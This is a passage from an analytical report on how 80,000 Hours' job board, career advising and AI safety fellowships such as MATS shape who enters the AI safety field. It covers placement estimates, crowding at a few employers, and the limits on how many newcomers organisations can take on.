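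80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 changes if all 266 respondents were exactly at the 30% threshold, and 266 if all were certain. The changes were spread across different problems and an unstated number of years, so they can't be turned into a yearly number of people entering AI safety. Another 26 respondents said that the advice had reduced their impact, mainly by demoralising them or steering them into careers that suited them badly. People who gave up on the advice are less likely to fill in a survey about it, so the true share of people whose impact it reduced is probably higher.

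### The placements beside the field's growth

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the field, up from its compiler's earlier estimate of about 400 in 2022. That is an average net gain of about 230 a year, or about 40% annual growth. If the field is closer to 3,000 people, as Qureshi's higher estimate allows, 40% growth would mean about 860 more people in the latest year. The range of 230 to 860 is wide, but the placements can be compared with it.

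The job board also covers fields other than AI safety, so the next calculation assumes that half of its 2024 placements were in AI safety. It also assumes that 30% of those would not have happened without the board, which is the minimum chance that 80,000 Hours accepts in its user survey. Both figures are guesses.

| | Known placements only | Three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Job-board placements in 2024 | 142 | 426 |
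| In AI safety, if half are | 71 | 213 |
| As a share of the field's yearly growth | 8–31% | 25–93% |
| Share if 30% would not have happened otherwise | 2–9% | 7–28% |

On these assumptions, the job board alone caused between 2% and 28% of the field's yearly growth. The lower half of that range seems more likely because some of the placements were grants or volunteer projects, and some went to people who already worked in the field and were changing employer. Growth is also net of departures, so more people join each year than the growth figure shows. Headhunting might add 25 people a year, or 3% to 11% of the growth, before subtracting those who would have moved anyway.

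The calculation leaves out the services whose effects are hardest to trace. If one call in fifty led to a move into AI safety that would not otherwise have happened, the 1,317 calls in 2024 would have caused about 26 such moves. If one in ten did, they would have caused about 130, possibly more than the job board. Articles, films and podcast episodes reach far more people, but there is no record of who changed course after them. The published numbers are consistent with the advice being responsible for either a large share of entrants or a fairly small one.

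### What else moves entrants

Friends and colleagues seem to matter at least as much as organisations. In the 2024 EA Survey, 42% of respondents named personal contact with others in the movement among the largest influences on their ability to do good, compared with 34% for all of 80,000 Hours' services. The gap was much wider among the most involved people, who were also the keenest on AI (61% to 32%). Fewer named conferences (23%) or local or university groups (18%).

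These routes overlap. In its 2018 notes, 80,000 Hours listed how 22 people with 10-point career changes first heard of it. Eight came through other parts of the effective altruism movement, three through a friend, and three through online promotion. According to the notes, people typically read the site for several years before changing course, and almost all of the most valuable changes involved some in-person contact with staff or the wider community.

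Zac Kenton's case shows how hard it is to divide the credit. In 2016 he was a doctoral student in theoretical physics planning an academic career. He discovered effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours career guide, joined the community and decided to move into AI safety. He took a data science job where some of his colleagues shared this interest, and then had a call in which 80,000 Hours helped him plan and put him in touch with researchers. By the time of the notes he was doing machine learning research at Oxford. Nobody can say whether he would have made the move without the colleagues or the call.

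In other cases, the advice changed where a person went but not which problem they worked on. Caleb, a New Zealand policy adviser, was already committed to reducing risks of human extinction when he applied for advice in 2017. 80,000 Hours pointed him towards programmes abroad, and he began a master's degree in security studies in Washington, DC. He thought he had less than a 50% chance of being on that path without the advice. Cases like his matter as much for crowding as newcomers do, because sending committed people to the same few places can create a queue without adding anyone to the field.

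Fellowships also make it harder to assign credit for hires. 80,000 Hours counts some fellowship places as job-board placements, including those on ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. When a MATS scholar is later hired as a researcher, the fellowship, the mentor and 80,000 Hours can all truthfully take credit.

Events in the world also change what people want to work on. Average priority ratings for most problems peaked in the 2020 survey, and Pedersen and Moss think the COVID-19 pandemic was probably among the causes. Ratings for AI have risen steadily since the surveys began including it, but 80,000 Hours ranked it first over the same years that AI systems were improving quickly, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Between 2022 and 2024, ratings rose only for AI risks and animal welfare. Biosecurity fell, although 80,000 Hours had kept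 it near the top of its list and ranked animal welfare lower. Respondents evidently don't just copy the ranking, though it may still have added to the rise of AI.

### Did the 2025 shift change where people went?

Comparing results from before and after 80,000 Hours announced its narrower focus on AGI in April 2025 has so far shown little about the effect of the change. Headhunting yielded 15 placements in the first part of 2025 under the strict test, compared with about nine in the two previous years. But in late April staff also launched an automated search tool that cut the human work per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes, and the number of searches in a quarter more than doubled. More searches would have produced more placements under the old strategy too.

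Other changes came at the same time. The marketing team cut its paid adverts, the new YouTube channel opened in July, and 80,000 Hours raised its bar for accepting applicants, which reduced calls by about 20%. Any of these could explain a change in where people went in 2025. If people usually change careers two years after first contact, the main effect of the shift on newcomers would not appear until 2027. The effect on people who were in contact with advisers before the shift might be small, since advisers already favoured those interested in AI.

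An earlier change in the advice gives some evidence that readers follow it. In 2018 staff raised the bar for recommending technical research on AI, and 80,000 Hours recorded fewer career changes into it. But the same staff also decided which career changes to count, and they appear to have become stricter about confirming them that year.

The calls would be the easiest place to get better evidence. Thousands of applicants a year get no call, and many of them must be about as promising as those who barely qualify for one. Advisers could hold a lottery for calls among applicants near the bar, then ask everyone two or three years later where they work. Suppose 10% of those without a call end up in AI safety and a call raises this to 15%. By a standard rule of thumb, the trial would need about 700 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, which would use about half a year's calls.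 If a call raised the figure only to 12%, each group would need nearly 4,000 people, or about three years of calls. An easier study could use the fact that advisers raised the bar in 2025, comparing people they turned down after the change with similar people they had accepted before it. The lottery would be more convincing, because the news about AI would also have changed between those two groups.

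Job board staff could publish a random selection of vacancies a few weeks late, then compare who applied and who got the jobs with the same data for vacancies published on time. They already tested different ways of ordering the listings at the end of 2025. A later survey of the movement could also compare answers to its questions about 80,000 Hours and AI with almost no extra effort, but this would show only whether the answers are correlated.

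None of these methods would settle whether a placement added anyone to the field. That would require asking each employer who their second choice was, whether they would have hired that person otherwise, and where that person works now.

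## Do job boards send applicants to the same few employers?

A job board can cause crowding without bringing anyone new into the field. If it shows everyone already looking for a job the same vacancies in the same order, some employers get more applicants and others get fewer. Whether this happens depends on which jobs the board's staff choose, how they order them and where people apply. There is good public evidence on the staff's choices, but very little on where people apply.

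### How staff choose the listings

Staff at 80,000 Hours pick each vacancy on its job board. According to the board's FAQ, they regularly check the vacancy pages of a set list of organisations, and hear of other roles from specialists, colleagues and members of the public. A role qualifies if it could help someone work on one of 80,000 Hours' key problems, or if it would build career capital, meaning the skills, experience, connections and credentials needed to work on those problems later. The review normally takes less than a minute for a familiar employer and type of role. Unfamiliar ones take longer, and staff sometimes ask an outside specialist.

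In 2019 staff reviewed about 20,000 vacancies and published 1,000 of them. By 2024 they were publishing almost 5,500 a year. In the two years to mid-2025 they more than halved the main staff time the board needed, partly by automating the work.

This process favours employers that the staff already know. Staff first have to notice a new organisation, and its vacancies then take longer to review. 80,000 Hours says the board probably under-represents new organisations, jobs outside the United States and Britain, and problems that its staff know less about. It also says the board may miss good roles at large organisations that advertise too many to check, which would make the listings less concentrated. Staff tell readers to treat a listing as a good sign and the lack of one as neutral. But someone with only an hour to search will mostly look at the listed jobs, so the unlisted ones still lose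 applicants.

The board's listings depend a lot on a few people's judgement. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, wrote that he once took down all its listings for Manifund, a funding platform, after reading the news, without announcing it. He also acknowledges that the staff's values shape what they post.

### How the board orders them

Users can sort the listings in four ways. "New" puts the latest day's roles first, and "Closing" puts the nearest deadline first. The other two combine the staff's rating of a role with its age, using a formula adapted from Hacker News, a technology news site. For "Recent Ranked", it is:

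Score = 1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^1.8

"Ranked" uses the same formula with an exponent of 1.1, so a role's score falls more slowly with age than under "Recent Ranked". Suppose one vacancy is rated 9 and another is rated 0. If they appeared on the same day, the first scores ten times as much. It stays ahead until it is about 3.6 times as old as the second under "Recent Ranked", and about eight times as old under "Ranked". If the second vacancy is two working days old, the first would still be above it at seven working days under "Recent Ranked" and at sixteen under "Ranked".

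Neither formula includes the number of people who have already clicked on a vacancy or applied for it. The problem ranking uses neglectedness to account for people already working on a problem, but the job ranking has no equivalent, so a vacancy keeps the same place whether it has five applicants or 500. Staff could give a lower rating to a job they expect to be popular, but a rating made on the day of publication can't account for later applications. Researchers have built job recommenders that do account for the number of applicants.

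80,000 Hours says its staff tested other ways of ordering the jobs on its board at the end of 2025 and found that the existing order performed best. It did not say how they measured performance, but the board had a quarterly target for clicks. A test judged by clicks would favour the order that sends the most people to vacancies, even if it sends them all to the same ones.

### What changed in 2025

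After 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI, Barnes began reorienting the board. 80,000 Hours describes several experiments, including tags that highlight the most important roles and sorting by relevance as well as date. The page of recommended organisations used to show the top organisations for each problem, and now mainly shows those with promising opportunities to help AGI go well, including some in biosecurity. For roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare, staff relied more on outside evaluators and accepted that they might miss less established employers.

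These changes probably concentrated attention at the top of the board and reduced the variety of employers outside AI. They could have increased the variety within AI, since staff who spend more time on a field can find more of its small employers.

The user portal's recommendations could also either spread applicants out or concentrate them. By August 2026 the board's front page on 80,000 Hours offered to match opportunities to a user's background and had a personalised chat. An insurance pricer and a chemist should get different matches, but two machine learning graduates with similar CVs would probably get the same ones. Those matches could suit each graduate and still lead both to apply to the same employers. It is not yet known which effect is larger.

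Most users of the board still choose jobs for themselves from the same list, and some reach the board before reading any advice. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2022 advert for someone to run the board, describes it as the second most common entry point to the website after the home page. Users spent about 670 hours a month there, more than on any other page.

### More clicks for each vacancy

The board's published totals give a rough measure of crowding over time.

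| Year | Vacancies | Clicks on vacancies | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Vacancies tripled over the period, but clicks rose more than sixfold. Clicks per vacancy fell in 2021 because staff added vacancies faster than the audience grew, so a board can reduce crowding by listing more jobs. Since then, the audience has grown faster than the number of vacancies.

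People don't apply for every vacancy they click on; someone might open thirty and apply for two. If one click in ten led to an application, the average vacancy in 2024 would have received about 17 applications through the board, but nobody has published the true proportion. It may also have fallen, because staff improved the site during these years, and easier browsing can lead people to open more vacancies without applying for more. Applicants per job could therefore have increased less than clicks did.

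The totals also cover every field on the board. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 105 AI roles a month in 2024, or about 1,260 for the year, 23% of all vacancies published. If clicks on AI roles grew faster than clicks on other roles, crowding in AI safety is worse than the board's average. The 23% share also suggests that the board moves fewer people into AI safety than the estimates above assumed. If AI roles led to placements at the same rate as other roles, they would account for about 33 of the 142 known placements in 2024, less than half of the 71 assumed above.

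Some of the crowding is unrelated to 80,000 Hours. According to CharityJob's *Recruiter Insights for April 2026* (2026), each job on the British charity-sector board received an average of 55 clicks on its "Apply" button in the first quarter of the year, 13% more than a year earlier. The increase was 19% in the second quarter (*Recruiter Insights for July 2026*, 2026). Clicking "Apply" is a stronger sign of interest than opening a vacancy, so the levels can't be compared with those on the 80,000 Hours board, but the growth is similar to that board's 17% rise between 2023 and 2024. People may be looking at more jobs everywhere.

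However, clicks on the 80,000 Hours board don't count people who see its listings on other sites. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, began listing full-time jobs in April 2026. Hasselblad says it includes most of the full-time roles from 80,000 Hours (*The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, 2026). The board had about 7,900 visitors a month by July, up from about 1,500 at the start of 2025, and 48% of them did not use other popular boards. That suggests roughly 3,800 people a month could find the same vacancies without being included in 80,000 Hours' count.

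### Which employers post the jobs

The most detailed evidence on employers comes from a fieldbuilder who analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026, using data from the board's manager. The postings came from 540 organisations, most of which she had never heard of.

| Employer | Postings | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 17.7% |
| – Anthropic alone | 253 | 6.9% |
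| Non-profits | 440 | 12.0% |
| Governments and public bodies | 386 | 10.6% |
| – UK AI Security Institute alone | 215 | 5.9% |
| Universities | 229 | 6.3% |
| Not classified | 1,954 | 53.5% |

The six companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The analyst sorted employers by simple rules and her own judgement, and left out many that did not clearly fit, particularly small companies, so the figure for non-profits is probably too low. 80,000 Hours found in its own study that non-profits posted the most AI roles in 2023 and 2024, except briefly in early 2024, when companies and governments overtook them. Its staff warned that this could be because they are better at finding jobs at other non-profits.

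Seven employers, the six companies and the UK institute, posted 860 of the vacancies, or 23.5%. The other 533 organisations averaged about five each over three years. The data do not give an exact share for the top five employers, but it was at least 19%. Anthropic and the UK institute posted 468 vacancies between them. The other five companies posted 392, and the three largest of those must have posted at least three fifths of that number. If almost all of the 392 came from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the top five's share would be about 23%. It could be higher still if the unclassified group includes a large employer.

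The vacancies are moderately concentrated, and an entrant who applied only to the seven big employers would miss more than three quarters of them. The counts are imperfect because an employer can post the same job twice or use one advert to hire several people, and many senior jobs never reach a public board.

People who apply to the same employer may not be competing with each other either. A security engineer and a policy analyst who both apply to Anthropic, for example, are applying for different jobs. Board staff tagged 49% of the AI companies' postings as needing information security skills, compared with 19% of all postings. In public bodies the most common tag was policy (55%), and in universities it was research (86%). Crowding is worst where many entrants have the same skill and want the same type of employer, which a table of employers alone can't show.

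All of this describes where the vacancies are, but applicants could be distributed very differently. The seven big employers have 23.5% of the vacancies, and if clicks were spread evenly, they would also get 23.5% of the clicks. If each of their vacancies instead attracted three times as many clicks as a vacancy elsewhere, because people know the names and staff highlight the roles, they would get 48%. The public data are consistent with either case.

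80,000 Hours also publishes breakdowns of the organisations where its users found jobs, but these count only successful candidates. An employer with two vacancies can hire two people whether 20 or 2,000 apply, so the number of hires is a poor measure of how many people applied. The best evidence would be applications per vacancy for each employer, but only the employers have those figures. The next best would be clicks per vacancy, which 80,000 Hours could presumably calculate from the data behind its yearly totals.

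### What employers see

The closest available evidence on applicants comes from employers. In 80,000 Hours' employer survey, about 21% of the top candidates had applied through the job board. The rest came by other routes, such as referrals, headhunting, other boards and the employers' own websites. Even if the board sent all its users to the same few employers, most of the strong candidates for those jobs would have come another way.

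Employers were also as satisfied with the board as in 2024, although it was sending them more weak applicants. This could happen if the number of strong applicants stayed about the same. For example, an employer might have received 100 applications through the board in 2024, 10 of them strong, and 150 in 2025, again with 10 strong. The employer would have more applications to read but would hire equally good people. The average applicant's chance of getting the job would fall by a third.

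This is congestion, although it may be a mild form. Extra weak applicants do little harm to a strong one if the employer can sort them quickly and accurately, but much more if a tired manager skims 150 forms and misses someone good. Satisfaction scores don't distinguish these cases, because employers never find out about the good candidates they missed. 80,000 Hours also presumably surveyed organisations it already knew, which may like the board more than others do.

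### Should the board list jobs at AI companies?

The argument about concentration overlaps with an older one about whether the board should send people to companies that build the most advanced AI. In 2023 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that readers thought the board was a list of high-impact jobs, when some roles were there mainly to build career capital. In a Twitter poll he had run, 55% of 140 voters said they had not known this and thought it mattered. His sample was small and self-selected, but some experienced users of the board agreed with him.

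He was particularly worried about jobs at organisations that might be doing harm. 80,000 Hours had said that some people could improve such an organisation from the inside. He replied that many readers had found the site through search engines or advertising, were not deeply involved in effective altruism, and would not know about this reasoning. The staff answered that they could not label roles as either direct impact or career capital, since every role offered some of both. But they agreed to make the most promising organisations stand out, rewrite their explanations and add a feedback form, and in September 2023 the critic said they had mostly resolved his complaint. The board now has a "Career development" tag and a filter that hides roles with that tag.

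At that time the board still included some jobs at AI companies that had little to do with safety. As late as February 2024, a staff member wrote that the board listed these jobs mainly because working at an AI company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

Later in 2024, another critic called for the board to remove OpenAI completely. He wrote that the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to its team working on the safety of superhuman AI and provided far less. He also cited agreements that had stopped former employees from criticising the company, and departing safety researchers who no longer trusted it. He accepted that some people might do useful work there, but thought this took skill and background knowledge that a public job board does not screen for. He thought the case against listing Anthropic was less clear.

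The board's manager replied that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put preventing catastrophe first, but that the board did not endorse organisations. Since the news about OpenAI broke, staff had listed only the company's information security and direct safety jobs, a small percentage of its vacancies. He defended listing the security jobs by arguing that even a reckless company should not leak its models to competitors. For the safety jobs, he relied on each team's stated aims. He said he would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or that changed its aims to give safety less weight.

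Critics doubted that a company's own descriptions were good evidence, since it could call ordinary product work "alignment". The manager's test of published research partly answers this, but it works slowly, so someone who joins a team because of its description could spend a year there before the staff realized they had misjudged it.

Another commenter asked who would do good safety work at OpenAI but needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about the job. In her view, OpenAI is so well known that a listing mostly lends it approval and adds little information. This goes too far, because a security engineer may know of OpenAI without knowing that it is hiring for a safety-related post this month. But the general point seems right. Most readers learn something new from a listing for a four-person research group, while a listing for a famous company mainly adds applicants to a pool that would have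 been large anyway. A board that wanted to reduce crowding would favour the small group, even if the two jobs were equally valuable.

The current policy of the 80,000 Hours job board is that a listing means "we endorse the role, not the organisation". Staff say that it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm for the sake of a greater good, but that other roles at a harmful organisation can be worth taking if they are significantly better than the person's other options. They warn that working there might change the person's values or signal support for harmful work, and they ask readers to research any employer themselves. The distinction between role and organisation is reasonable, but readers can easily miss it on a website that also has a page of recommended organisations.

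The narrower rule for OpenAI may not have reduced concentration. 80,000 Hours said in early 2025 that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings from OpenAI over the previous year and more from Google DeepMind. Anthropic accounts for 39% of the six companies' postings in the three-year data. Fewer OpenAI listings may lead people who want to work at a leading AI company to apply to its rivals instead.

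### A board with a wider selection

Probably Good has tried to list a wider range of jobs. In *We’re scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles*, its staff say they roughly tripled their listings to more than 800, partly by looking for causes, regions and organisations that they thought got too little attention in effective altruism.

In the discussion under Hasselblad's announcement, Probably Good's staff said that about 20% of their roles carry a "highlighted" label, which marks employers whose impact they are more confident about. They designed the board mainly for people who would also consider the other 80%. They argued that for many of these people, personal fit and the chance to make a difference that nobody else would make could matter more than the employer's reputation. Someone choosing from this larger group is less likely to compete with readers of 80,000 Hours.

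However, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board takes most of its full-time listings from 80,000 Hours and from Probably Good's highlighted roles. It leaves out most of the 80% where Probably Good's selection differs most from the others. After the launch, an organiser of a student group in Cambridge said he had been referring people to different boards depending on their interests. Now that one board had most of the roles, he struggled to see why he would recommend another, though he might still mention all three. If other organisers reach the same conclusion, their members will start from the same list, whatever their interests. Barnes replied that he was glad to have several strong boards with different philosophies, and that they might differ more as 80,000 Hours added new features. He suggested the 80,000 Hours board for people who expected AI to transform the world within a few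 years, and said people unsure about this would find more variety elsewhere. This advice would spread people across causes, but most of those entering AI safety would still use a single board.

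## Why do strong applicants struggle in a field said to need people?

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nick (2026) asked why good candidates could not find work in a field that kept appealing for more of them. He wrote that every new vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, some with elite credentials. He asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if the problems were so neglected and they had money. He suspected that a few people got paid posts while the rest had to donate, volunteer or do research in their spare time, and he thought advisers should say so plainly if that was the case.

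Barnes, who manages the job board, said many applicants have great credentials but don't fit the role, which often needs a particular skill and a lot of background knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism. He also said a problem can need more people while the organisations working on it have too few managers to take them on. He added that competition is fiercest at effective altruist organisations and that there were many valuable jobs elsewhere.

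Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally pick the one who needs the least training, but that the rejected applicants can fairly conclude it has plenty of people. He wrote that technology companies hired imperfect candidates and trained them when they urgently needed staff during the pandemic. He asked why more money was not going into managers and training if management was the real limit.

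Other commenters blamed the message itself. One compared it to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement is accurate, but the other customers feel cheated and may not come back. A charity worker doubted that anyone could write a warning that did not also put off the rare people the charities needed.

Barnes and his critics agree that there are many capable applicants and few places, but disagree about whether employers could create more places if they tried.

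### How many people the organisations can take on

A field's absorptive capacity is the number of new people its organisations can manage, mentor and pay in a given period. Whichever is scarcest of management, mentoring and money sets the limit. Suppose a research group has money for 20 new researchers but only four senior staff, who can each supervise three people. It can take on 12. If 300 people apply, it will reject 288, however good they are. More money or more applicants would not change this, but a fifth supervisor would make room for three more people. The group badly needs supervisors but has no room for a thirteenth junior researcher, so its claim to need more people is true but misleads junior applicants.

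John Teichman of MATS, the fellowship programme, found much the same problem when he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision suffers, so organisations look for people who can work almost alone from the start. Because a bad hire wastes supervision, they also give more weight to a recommendation from a known colleague who has worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or even publications. An applicant with an excellent degree but no contacts in the field therefore lacks the evidence these organisations trust most.

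Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions, without counts. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews were about policy. He concludes that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs because mentors get to watch candidates work for months, and MATS benefits from that conclusion. But his finding about senior staff is more believable coming from MATS, since it implies that employers have less need of the junior researchers MATS mostly produces.

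A few large organisations did not fit the pattern. They had room for more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

The shortage of supervisors also depends partly on the standard that organisations set. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Many people are evidently willing to mentor, though those whose judgement MATS rates highly may be scarce. Its cohorts have about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, which is a high number of mentors per fellow. MATS could offer more places by accepting weaker mentors or giving each mentor three fellows. Its staff may be right not to, because bad supervision can waste a year of someone's work, but this is a choice about quality, and Nick was right to ask about it.

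Economics partly answers his question about training managers. An organisation that spends a year turning a researcher into a manager pays the whole cost, but a rival can then hire that manager. Each organisation therefore trains fewer managers than the field needs. Funders benefit whichever organisation the manager joins, so they could pay for the training, as they already pay for fellowships for the same reason. This supports Nick's view that the field could buy more capacity, though it would take time.

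AI may make the problem worse. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code without noticing. They expected that within two to five years, demand would fall for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's plans. That is a forecast, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate the forecasts in its 2024 report were.

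### How hard it is to get a fellowship

Fellowships are the usual way for researchers to gain the trusted reference that employers want, so they are competitive too. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 received offers, or 5.7%.

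Other programmes are harder to get into. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) is the most useful overview. Zurek collected every post and document she could find on hiring in the field from a period of about three years, interviewed five senior operations professionals and talked to several other people in the field. She reports, from her own then-unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical research programmes in 2026. She had been in the field for only four months and warns that her review relies heavily on a few sources, especially MATS, so it should not count as independent confirmation of Teichman's findings.

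A low acceptance rate can make the field look more closed than it is, because the rate is calculated per application, not per person. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places. Every fellowship accepts 3%, but if nobody gets two offers, 300 of the 1,000 people get a place. The average rate also hides big differences between applicants. At MATS, 16% of the 804 people who reached the last stage in summer 2026 received an offer, while most other applicants never had their application read by a mentor.

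The AI safety field's estimated net growth is about 230 to 860 people a year, and two to eleven times as many people finish fellowships. Yet MATS reports that 80% of the fellows it trained before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and a separate count of alumni from several programmes found a similar share. If that held for all fellows, 1,600 to 2,000 a year would be joining a field estimated to grow by at most 860.

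The simplest explanation is that the 80% figure does not apply to everyone. Zurek thinks the share is probably lower for short and remote programmes. SPAR, which is remote and part-time, took about 300 people in one round, nearly three times as many as MATS. Some people also do several fellowships, and others already work in the field or go on to further study. The field may also have grown faster in 2026. But unless the growth estimates are far too low, many fellows will not find a permanent job in AI safety soon after they finish.

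### Unfilled places

Some evidence suggests the field has room for more people. Zurek found that many research fellowships, and at least a few policy programmes, accept fewer people than they have capacity for despite receiving plenty of applications. A shortage of mentors doesn't explain these empty places. Either most applicants fall below the programmes' standards, or staff can't tell which ones meet them.

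MATS (2026) studied applications from five cohorts and compared them with the ratings mentors later gave fellows in the four cohorts that had finished. All the information in an application together explained about 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a timed coding test predicted admission well, but in three cohorts they had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. These results cover only people who got in, nearly all of whom had strong applications, so the same information would probably predict more across all applicants. Even so, MATS is probably still rejecting many people who would have done as well as those it accepted.

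More applicants help employers, but less than you might expect from the increase in numbers. One commenter in the February discussion argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably worse. Suppose the quality of an application explains a quarter of the variation in job performance, and both follow a bell curve. The person with the strongest of 30 applications would then be expected to perform better than about 85% of applicants, and the person with the strongest of 300 better than about 92%. The commenter was wrong to dismiss that gain, but it requires 270 more people to apply, and the employer benefits without paying for their time.

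Applying takes considerable time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, a log of several applications, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours on MATS without getting an offer. The general form took four hours, the applications to particular mentors took 13, and a coding test and a work test together took five. If everyone in the next round spent four hours on the general form and those who reached the last stage spent another 13 on mentor applications, the total was about 19,000 hours, or roughly 150 for each place offered. One person's log is weak evidence of how long others spend, and some of the work can be reused, since yeedrag advises polishing the MATS answers and copying them into other forms.

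Fellowships have been adding places. Pivotal, a research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and MATS went from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. OpenAI announced a fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, Anthropic's programme now covers security, reinforcement learning and economics as well as safety. A Pivotal staff member guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed about the same for two years because capacity grew with interest, and MATS's figures for 2025 and 2026 are consistent with that.

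Some of the new capacity is in permanent jobs. In September 2026, *Open Thread 451*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, listed a new institute that aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and up to 100 by September 2027. It also advertised grants of up to $20 million from Coefficient Giving for founders of new AI safety organisations. The blogger was still working out a good answer for readers who were not founders, mathematicians or employees of AI companies.

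### Who is missing

The applicants and the vacancies are often for different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Who is trying to enter | Who employers lack |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 2,000 to 2,500 fellows finishing in 2026 | Senior researchers and research managers |
| Policy | Perhaps several hundred fellows a year | People with both technical and policy skills, and experienced political operators |
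| Operations and fieldbuilding | Often hundreds of applicants per vacancy | Heads of operations, chiefs of staff, and fieldbuilders who know AI safety well |
| Grantmaking | No figures | Almost any capable grantmaker |
| Security | No figures | Information security specialists |

Most of the table comes from Zurek's review, and she is least sure of the entry on policy, where the best public source dates from 2023. A 2025 survey by Barnes and Benjamin Todd, which asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations what they wanted in a hire, supports some of the table. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* lists the hardest people to find as good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The order means little because 80,000 Hours did not publish the questions, the number of people who gave each answer or the response rate.

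The newsletter that announced the results reassured readers that they did not need ten years of experience or a niche skill, and that one to three years of policy experience was plenty for a policy role. Teichman's interviewees, who wanted people who could already work alone, seem to contradict this, but the two studies mostly cover different jobs. The survey's advice that a short course could be enough background for someone with one to three years of relevant experience explicitly excluded technical research, Teichman's main subject. Someone who reads the newsletter and then applies for a technical research job is still likely to be disappointed.

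Grantmaking shows how small the groups that are short of people can be. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who together give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. She expected them to fall further behind if Anthropic went public, since many of its employees might then give money to AI safety. Anthropic had gone public by November 2026 (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Grantmaking teams have been growing fast, and one funder went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. But 50 more would roughly double the worldwide total, while 50 more junior researchers would equal about 2% of a year's fellows.

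A lack of experienced people does not necessarily explain the shortage in grantmaking. One grantmaker told Zurek that funders often prefer to hire young people who share their goals and let them learn, because the field loses too much when a senior person leaves other AI safety work. Zurek points out that this grantmaker had also started young.

In other roles, employers make the shortage worse by insisting on people who already know the field. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety. When a reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find because few have "fieldbuilder" as a job title. Another reader, not persuaded, wrote that the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded 130 years ago, has about four million members, and that unions, churches and voter registration drives employ tens of thousands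 of people to do this kind of work.

Zurek's critic makes the stronger argument, at least for roles in which someone could learn about AI safety on the job. Barnes is right about fit for the jobs as employers have designed them, but some employers could design them differently. One organisation received 670 applications for a special projects post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to go further. Some of these candidates would have failed later, since another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. But at least one of the people rejected in such a round could probably have done the job after six months of training.

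The appeals have become stronger since Nick complained about them. In late 2026, Rodriguez's 80,000 Hours podcast episode *It's still up to us in 2027* asked listeners to make a plan that week and apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She said most of the work was badly understaffed and organisations could not find the right people. But she warned that listeners might hear nothing back, and that many people drop out when they see how much work a career change takes.

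That warning answers much of Nick's complaint about honesty. But the appeal is still addressed to "literally everybody who can help", and most of the people it reaches will not be chiefs of staff or security specialists.

### Does the advice cause the skew towards research?

80,000 Hours is probably one reason strong applicants struggle. Its list of roles put technical research first as late as 2024, and readers take about two years on average to act on such advice. The 2026 list instead favours fieldbuilding, grantmaking and scaling organisations. If the ranking is the main cause, the number of applicants for research roles should fall over the next two years and the number for the other roles should rise.

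The design of the training programmes seems to matter more. A 2025 count found more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of which were for people who did not want to do research. Those three were the hardest to get into, each accepting no more than 2% of applicants. If entrants had all been following advice to do research, these places should have been easier to get than the others. The low acceptance rates suggest that plenty of people want other kinds of work but have few places to train for it. Part of the difference may be that more people meet the basic requirements for a generalist programme and so apply.

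Fellowships also affect who gets non-research jobs. In the February discussion, a commenter who had talked to many mid-career professionals complained that employers prefer a couple of years in effective altruism or a related cause to much more senior experience elsewhere. A research fellowship is one of the few ways to get that background, so a would-be operations manager may first have to compete as a researcher. Zurek thinks the most promising route for a generalist is through personal contacts.

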